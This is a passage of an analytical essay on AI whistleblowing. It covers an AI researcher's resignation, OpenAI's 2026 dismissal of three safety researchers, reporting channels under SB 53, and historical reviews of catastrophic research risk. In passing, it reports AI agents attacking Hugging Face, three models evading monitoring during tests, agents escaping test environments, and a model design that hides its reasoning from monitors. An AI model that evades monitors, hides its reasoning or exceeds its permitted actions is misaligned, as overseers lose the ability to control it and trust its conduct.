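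We can be more confident that Coxon prompted the statements by other employees, since Hubinger was replying to his posts and others followed within days. Some AI workers also used the moment to urge their executives to pause. In Congress, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring from AI workers a wake-up call. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reports that Sanders and a colleague introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It also quotes Bonta as saying that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta's lawsuit, however, concerns the attack on Hugging Face, and he could have brought it even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

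Congress has not passed any binding limit on the speed of AI development. Coxon drew far more attention to the danger, but he gave officials no new facts to act on.

Other employees had resigned publicly earlier that year. On 16 February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at leading AI companies had quit in the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, quit with a warning that the world was in peril and turned to poetry. Reporter.gr's story on Coxon, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, also mentions his departure. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

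Sharma's warning had much less effect than Coxon's, although Sharma's job had given him a closer view of Anthropic's safeguards. By September, agents had attacked Hugging Face and more than a thousand employees had signed a letter about the pace of progress, so people were more willing to listen. Coxon's language was also blunter, and Hubinger's reply made it harder to treat him as an eccentric. None of this makes Coxon's evidence better than Sharma's. Hitzig's complaint was about advertisements in ChatGPT, not extinction, and was the easiest of the three to check because anyone with an account could see them.

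### Objections to going outside

Companies worry about their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies. Late amendments to the bill responded by limiting who could report a danger that breaks no law. But a safety researcher, whom the law still covers, may know as many secrets as an engineer. Limiting who receives a report could protect those secrets better, and SB 53 already does much of this.

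Researchers call true information an information hazard if it could help someone cause harm. For example, a precise account of how the three models evaded monitoring could help a criminal make another model do the same. Under SB 53, the emergency office may show reports about companies' internal use of models only to staff with a specific need to know. The engineer can reduce the danger further by leaving the method of evasion out of her report. She can give the attorney general the dates, the names of the models and the location of the test logs, and he can then demand the logs from the company. She also has less need to copy confidential files, which could get her into legal trouble.

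Foreign intelligence services could steal a report about an AI company's weak security from any office that keeps a copy. One proposed safeguard is for employees to report in confidence to officials with security clearances. American intelligence staff can already take urgent concerns to an inspector general, who can pass them to the intelligence committees in Congress, but employees of private AI companies have no equivalent.

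An official with a security clearance may not understand machine learning. Saunders's proposal for a technically trained official addresses that problem, but the official could still suppress a warning without anyone outside knowing. It would help to require officials to tell a congressional committee how many warnings they received and what they did about each. Letting one federal office receive every warning would be unwise, since a president who thought the danger was a hoax could appoint someone who ignored them all.

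Clear rules could also reduce the risk, raised by Joshua Achiam, that companies will shut safety staff out of sensitive meetings. A manager who knows that a colleague may take a suspected violation to the attorney general, but may not give the company's plans to a newspaper, has less reason to exclude her. Some managers will still exclude such colleagues, because even an investigation that finds nothing takes up people's time. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face to make sure that employees didn't suffer retaliation. Managers can see from this request that regulators are watching, though it can't restore trust within a team.

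The last objection is that a mistaken warning can frighten millions of people. A regulator or an outside evaluator should check a factual claim, such as the missing fix, before anyone publishes it. Nobody could have checked Coxon's forecast that way, and no official should have the power to approve an opinion before someone expresses it. The best safeguard is for employees to say which parts of a warning they have seen and which parts they predict. Coxon did this when Axios asked him, but many people who saw his posts probably never read that interview.

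The table compares the main routes, mostly for an employee in California.

| | Internal channels | Regulators | Legislators | The press | Public resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months | Usually months | Weeks for a hearing, years for a law | Days to weeks | Immediate |
| Expertise | High | Some in the EU's AI Office, limited in California's agencies | Limited, but committees can call experts | Varies, but reporters can consult experts | The employee's own |
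| Independence from the company | Low | High | High, though companies lobby them | High | High, unless the employee still owns shares |
| Leak risk | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | High | Low if the employee gives only opinions |
| Legal protection | Good for reports of violations, patchy for lawful dangers | Good for reports of violations, patchy for lawful dangers | Some, mainly for testimony about violations | Very little in the US, more in the EU and UK | Little, and confidentiality agreements still apply |
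| Power to stop the work | Immediate, if executives agree | Fines and lawsuits; the EU can restrict sales of a model | Only by passing a law | None, except through public pressure | None, unless many key staff leave together |

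## What do the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 show?

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them say OpenAI gave their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason. Some employees' jobs require them to share information with outsiders. For example, an outside evaluator can't make sense of a developer's logs unless somebody at the company answers questions about them, and that person has to know how much they may say.

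### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked together on a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Researchers call this ability monitorability. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter from AI employees made popular. All three criticised the industry openly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

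The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid model designs that hide more of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

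Greenblatt was also helping METR read the logs of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company began looking for a leaker. Its security team questioned people including the three researchers, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny being the source.

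OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

The researchers replied on 8 October by publishing a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

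The next day OpenAI's research leaders posted a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said in public |
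|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation | It hadn't approved Signal, but using Signal wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same |
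| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

### What the disappearing messages prove

The Journal later reported that security officers who examined the phones saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. This detail drew the most attention, and other outlets repeated it with fewer qualifications. The Hans India ran the headline *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, which makes the chats the cause of all three dismissals, although Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason.

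Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages when firing them. This is more specific than Korbak's account of 8 October, when he wrote that he had received no details of what he had said or done. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told him that he had used the wrong app but not which message was at fault.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, using them is poor evidence of leaking. If, for example, 90 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of innocent safety researchers use them, an investigator who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of someone should raise it only to about 14 per cent on learning that the person does.

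The dismissed employees may still have broken a rule by using an unapproved app. A company has good reason to want records of what its staff tell an evaluator, especially during an investigation that regulators may later want to examine. But using an unapproved app is much less serious than giving away a model's design, and OpenAI's phrase "mishandled sensitive information" could cover both.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

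The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Both accept that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, that he and Greenblatt used Signal, and that Wang could open an executive's email. OpenAI also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. The two sides disagree about whether any secret reached someone who shouldn't have had it, and about why OpenAI fired the three employees.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and says OpenAI never raised this with the researchers. Outsiders can't tell whether there was a further breach or, if there was, whether it involved the memo. If the messages are gone, OpenAI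 may not know everything they contained either.

The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work. The timing is consistent with this, since they were pressing the company on monitorability when it began its inquiry. But OpenAI had let them speak bluntly for some time, and Balesni had published his estimate of the risk of extinction while he worked there. If the company wanted to punish people for predicting extinction, it could have done so earlier. It may have objected more to a campaign that could restrict its next model.

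OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but as Mowshowitz points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI will allow next.

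The investigators may instead have made an honest mistake. Balesni wrote that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### Where permission to talk to an evaluator ends

That summer, Greenblatt was a contractor for METR, the chief scientist of another safety organisation and the author of a proposal that OpenAI might not have wanted to adopt. Korbak could therefore message him about the Hugging Face logs as part of his own job, but a message about Astra's design might have been a serious breach. Permission to talk to someone doesn't settle which subjects they may discuss, which app to use or whether that person may use the answer for something else.

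The researchers describe these limits as unclear. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time. They also say several times that they followed the company's "norms". That is a weaker claim than saying they followed its written rules, because colleagues can all ignore a rule for months before somebody enforces it. A company that has let a rule go unenforced is entitled to start enforcing it, but it should warn people first.

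Anthropic's rule is clearer, and employees can follow it without guessing. When the company gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. But an architecture can itself be the danger. An employee who fears that a new design will make a model impossible to monitor couldn't explain the design to METR, though she might be able to report that monitoring now catches fewer violations than before.

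No independent party seems to have decided whether Korbak and Balesni went too far. OpenAI set the limits, investigated the suspected breach and chose the punishment. It had also disagreed with Korbak about those limits. He had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Her concern was legitimate, but a company that has just had this argument with an employee is poorly placed to be his only judge.

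METR couldn't replace OpenAI as judge. METR has since hired Greenblatt, and it declined to comment to NPR on the firings. The board's safety committee could appoint an outside lawyer with a technical adviser, who would read the company's file, hear from the researchers and promise to keep the company's secrets.

### Proving a breach without revealing the secret

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and doubts that a public exchange would resolve anything. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it might have good reasons for the dismissals but find them hard to explain. He also notes that OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner exactly which action had got him fired in 2024 and that this made the company look worse, so its lawyers may have learned to say less.

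The need to protect secrets explains only part of this silence, because a company can describe a breach without revealing the secret. OpenAI could say, if it were true, that on a certain date one of the researchers sent an outsider details of an unreleased model's design without a manager's approval. Competitors would learn almost nothing from that. Readers would still have to trust the company, but the researcher could respond to a specific accusation.

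Secrecy is an even worse reason for telling the researchers nothing, since they presumably already know whatever they are accused of revealing. All three say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. It could have given them one in confidence and left out anything that would identify a witness. A judge can usually read sensitive documents under seal, so a trade secret needn't prevent a court from deciding who is right.

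### The reaction in Congress and from advocates

After the Journal's first report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. OpenAI had not yet named the researchers or said what they had shared, so he could not have known whether they were whistleblowers. He had also just proposed a law to pause the development of advanced AI.

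His later letter was more useful. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave any.

The letter also repeats a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An investigator could check this claim against messages and test logs, and it bears more directly on public safety than the question of who used Signal.

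People who support whistleblowers mostly sided with the researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in how people see this case. Their argument also assumes that the researchers shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share, which the company disputes. Their stronger point is that OpenAI has been slow to disclose its agents' attacks, which gives outsiders a reason not to take its word.

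Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If employees are afraid to talk, evaluators will learn less, even with access to OpenAI's offices and systems.

### How the law would treat each side's story

Even if everything the researchers say is true, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably have no protection of their own, because neither California's laws nor Senator Grassley's bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. An employee who talks to an evaluator therefore depends on her employer's permission, so it matters a great deal who decides what that permission covered.

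Their warnings inside the company have a better chance of legal protection. Their letter doesn't allege a violation of law, so section 1102.5 probably wouldn't help, but all three seem to have had the kind of safety job that SB 53 covers. SB 53 requires a specific and substantial danger, and a worry that the industry might one day build models nobody can monitor is probably too remote. A claim would be much stronger if it rested on a warning to a senior executive that a particular model had already hidden the reasoning its developers relied on to control it.

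They would then have to show that such a warning contributed to the dismissals, and OpenAI could still try to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

If OpenAI fired the three only for how they handled information, as it says, they would lose a retaliation case, however many good warnings they had given. They could also lose if OpenAI was sincerely mistaken about the leak, since an honest mistake isn't retaliation.

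The main unanswered question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who did the same things but never raised a safety concern. The company may already have cases to compare, since its security staff also questioned other employees about the leak. If some of them used disappearing messages for similar work and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weak. If OpenAI can show that one of the three people it fired gave an outsider a specific secret without permission, that dismissal would be much easier to defend.

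Each case also has a simpler fact to check. A written authorisation could show what OpenAI allowed Balesni to discuss with Greenblatt, and OpenAI's instructions for the METR investigation could show what it allowed Korbak to discuss. The email system's logs may show how often Wang opened the executive's messages and how soon she reported it.

No lawsuit or official complaint by the three seems to have become public by early December, nor has any finding by a court or agency. The Vanguard USA describes California's suit against OpenAI as being about the attack on Hugging Face. Casar's letter can't compel the company to answer, but *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena documents when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigation file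 and question the people who made the decision.

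## Who judged earlier claims that research could cause a catastrophe?

OpenAI was the judge in its own dispute with the researchers it fired in October. Similarly, when someone feared that scientists' research might cause a catastrophe, the people who judged the fear usually wanted the work to go ahead. Three such fears are well documented: that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, and that a laboratory would create a germ that could start a pandemic.

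### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility as early as 1942 that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). Air is mostly nitrogen, and very hot nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough, heat from the first reactions might set off more in the surrounding air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

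Teller worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski, and they set out the argument with Cloyd Marvin in report LA-602. The reaction can spread only if burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it mainly through the radiation that electrons give off as they fly past nuclei in a very hot gas. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

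Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei would react almost whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the highest temperatures they considered, the losses were less than three times the gains, but only a bomb much larger than any then planned could heat enough air that much. They admitted that a more complicated kind of burning was a distant possibility. They also called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

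The Los Alamos physicists had satisfied themselves before the first test in July 1945 that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but the report on their calculation dates from 1946, after three bombs had exploded. It was also secret, so physicists outside the project couldn't check it for mistakes. A physicist at Los Alamos who doubted the calculation could safely have told only colleagues, since publishing those doubts during the war would have revealed the bomb to Germany. Edward Teller raised the fear and then helped to judge it. That shows he took it seriously, but he was also keen to build much bigger bombs.

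Compton could have argued for stopping, and in a 1959 interview he reportedly said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no such figure in LA-602, or any results from which to derive one. Kent, a physicist, asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

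Much larger bombs have since exploded without igniting the air, so the physicists seem to have been right. But the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it tested in 1954. It predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because the designers had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

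### Strange matter and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Walter Wagner, a member of the public, asked in a letter to Scientific American whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it wouldn't, but mentioned another disaster that he thought "not plausible". In this scenario, the collider might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks, which might convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), calls it ironic that Wilczek seems to have started this second fear while trying to calm the first.

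Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one was Wilczek himself. Another, Wit Busza, led one of the collider's experiments. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason for delay.

They gave two kinds of argument. The first was theoretical. Strangelets could destroy the Earth only if strange matter was stable, very small lumps of it lasted long enough, a collision could make one, and that lump had a negative charge, so that it attracted nuclei. They thought each of these unlikely. The second argument was that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years.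 They estimated that this had caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of an earlier accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

RHIC's collisions involved heavier nuclei and higher energies, so the reviewers had to make assumptions before they could use the Moon's survival as evidence about RHIC's safety. Under a pessimistic set of assumptions, the first version of their paper could show only that the risk over the collider's lifetime was below about one in 10,000. They described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A one in 10,000 risk to the 6 billion people then alive would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the reviewers revised the paper, lowering the bound to about one in 100,000 and removing the reassuring description. They declined to say what level of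 risk would be acceptable. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

A group of theorists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, obtained a much smaller upper bound on the risk, one in 50 million for ten years of running. They added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, so their bound would allow a chance of disaster of up to 100 per cent over the whole time. The group was more independent than Brookhaven's panel in one respect, since CERN might have gained from a delay at a rival laboratory. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so it also had reason to hope they were safe.

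Kent objects that physicists and administrators decided what risk to humanity was acceptable without comparing it with the limits society sets elsewhere. He calculates that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the probability of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly two million times lower than the CERN group's bound. That bound is only an upper limit on the risk, which may be zero, and Kent does not argue that the collider was dangerous. He wants people with no stake in an experiment to take part in the debate, and he wants the acceptable risk to be agreed in advance.

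CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in September 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) appeared that June, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. It argued that for billions of years some cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies than the LHC can reach, without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray produced would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could produce something slow enough to stay. The review therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such an object and have survived.

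The reasons for confidence that black holes posed no danger had changed since 1999. Brookhaven's reviewers calculated that gravity would be far too weak to form one, but advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. Physicists then relied on the theory that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once, which nobody had observed. In 2008 two physicists argued that even a stable one would be harmless, since otherwise white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have. Keeping the conclusion while changing the reasons may look suspicious, but honest scientists also replace weak arguments with better ones. The 2008 argument was better because it worked even if black holes do not evaporate.

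### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first part of the sum is 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000, or just under one in a billion. The second is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the report's figure. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 800.

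The chance that the report has a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument in the CERN group's paper on strangelets has about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 0.3 per cent.

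The argument that RHIC was safe had a flaw that none of the experts who approved the collider had noticed. In 2005, when it had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless.

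The formula doesn't show that colliders are dangerous, because the answer in the example depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to measure that. If that chance is one in ten billion instead of one in 10,000, the total stays close to the report's one in a billion. Physicists could reasonably say that most mistakes in their calculations would leave the Earth as safe as before. Ord and colleagues reply that the safety report should have argued for this, and that an interdisciplinary group should have examined it. That seems a fair demand, since doing both would cost little compared with a collider.

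They also recommend dividing the assessors into two teams that take turns criticising each other. One tries to assess the risk objectively, and the other tries to show that the danger is real. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes something similar and explains why ordinary scientific habits are a poor guide here. Researchers rightly ignore ideas with a 1 per cent chance of being true, because otherwise they would get nothing done, but a 1 per cent chance of error is alarming if the error could end the world.

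### The lawsuit against the collider

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC. They argued that the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, should first have assessed its environmental impact. The judge dismissed the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American contribution was too small for the environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because a speculative fear of future harm gave Wagner no standing to sue, and no court considered whether the collider was safe.

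Johnson thinks a court that reached that question would have found its usual methods nearly useless. Before granting an injunction, an American judge considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win and how much each side stands to lose. If the plaintiffs say an experiment could destroy the Earth, their possible loss outweighs any harm from delaying it, however unlikely that loss is, so anyone with a frightening theory could stop any research. To avoid this, the judge has to dismiss some theories as too improbable. But she can't follow the physics herself, and most of the experts who understand it work in the same field as the experimenters.

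A confident estimate from one of these experts wouldn't settle the matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC safety report, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may follow from the physics if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

Johnson suggests that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument. A judge who knows no physics can still find out who chose the reviewers, what the reviewers stood to lose, and whether earlier versions of the argument failed. The judge can use the answers to decide whether to seek a second opinion, but not to determine whether the Earth is safe, since a biased panel may still be correct.

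### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter germs so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to predict and prepare for pandemics. This research became publicly controversial in late 2011, after two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. That December, before the studies appeared, the heads of the US agency that funds much of this research defended it in the Washington Post under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), a fierce critic, says that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the article discouraged other virologists from giving their opinions.

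The government issued rules in 2012, 2014 and 2017, but officials at the funding agencies still played an important part in the reviews. Emails published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know suggest how informal such a review could be. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how, in 2016, a committee of government scientists discussed whether coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, but let them go ahead without deeper checks. Whether research of this kind had anything to do with the Covid pandemic remains disputed.

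A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a germ more transmissible or helping it resist treatment.

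If a project might produce one of these results but isn't clearly banned, several people judge it in turn:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project falls under the rules.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, whose members must have no conflict of interest, helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
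4. The funding agency decides.

The national body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. It may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules didn't apply. These rules make it much more independent than the panels that reviewed the colliders. But agencies were supposed to set up the body by 18 October, and by early December they had apparently not announced that they had done so. Research that might be dangerous remains suspended until the body and the agencies' own guidance are in place.

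The suspension has drawbacks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

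Much of the dispute is about how likely a danger must be for the policy to apply. The policy covers results that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers could disagree about which category a one in 1,000 chance of creating a pandemic virus falls into. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore recommends objective criteria for what counts as dangerous.

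Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the funding agencies. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a separate board. According to GAO, the government's auditor, the board would have to approve federal funding for high-risk projects. Neither arrangement would give the government the same control over a private company that pays for its own experiments. The July policy doesn't bind institutions that receive no federal money, but it strongly encourages them to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts.

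### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Atomic bomb | Colliders | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the fear | A physicist on the project | Members of the public and physicists | Scientists and the public |
| Who judged it | Physicists on the project | Mostly physicists chosen by the laboratories | The funders, and from 2026 a national review body as well |
| Evidence | Calculations with pessimistic assumptions | Established physics and the survival of the Moon and stars | Laboratory results, past accidents and expert opinion |
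| Independence | Very low | Low to moderate | Low at first, higher under the new rules |
| Who could stop the work | The project's leaders and the government | The laboratories and the governments that fund them | The funders, but only for research they pay for |

The physicists had two advantages that nobody assessing AI has. The first was a well-tested theory. LA-602 could exaggerate every danger and still show that the fire would go out, because physics limits how much energy nitrogen can release. AI companies have no comparable theory for predicting what their next model will be able to do or whether their controls will hold.

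The second advantage was a natural experiment, since some cosmic rays already collide at higher energies than the LHC produces. AI companies have only tested models less capable than the next one. If ten earlier models did no great harm, that is little evidence about an eleventh that can do things none of them could.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger launch instead. It considers the objection that the engineers who warned against that launch could rely on objective probabilities, which nobody has for AI. It replies that the difference is one of degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to take expert estimates about AI seriously, but it doesn't make them precise. The paper also rejects the comparison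 with Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

For AI, the formula therefore matters most when an argument yields an extremely low probability, as one in a company's safety report might. Suppose the company estimates a one in 100,000 chance that a model escapes control. If there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 100 chance of escape if it is, the overall chance of escape is about one in 1,000. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for flaws in the argument than checking the final number.

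It also applies to an employee who is nearly certain of disaster. Suppose her argument implies a 99 per cent chance of extinction, but she accepts a 30 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she would put the risk at 5 per cent. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 5, or about 71 per cent. That is still terrifying, but she can no longer treat extinction as inevitable.

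AI is easier to judge than a collider in one way. A collider's first dangerous strangelet would have destroyed the Earth, whereas AI agents have already escaped their test environments without causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument about a catastrophe against smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. If a company predicts that its monitoring will miss one evasion in 10,000, and it misses three out of a few hundred attempts in a month, the company's argument is wrong, whatever the chance of extinction.

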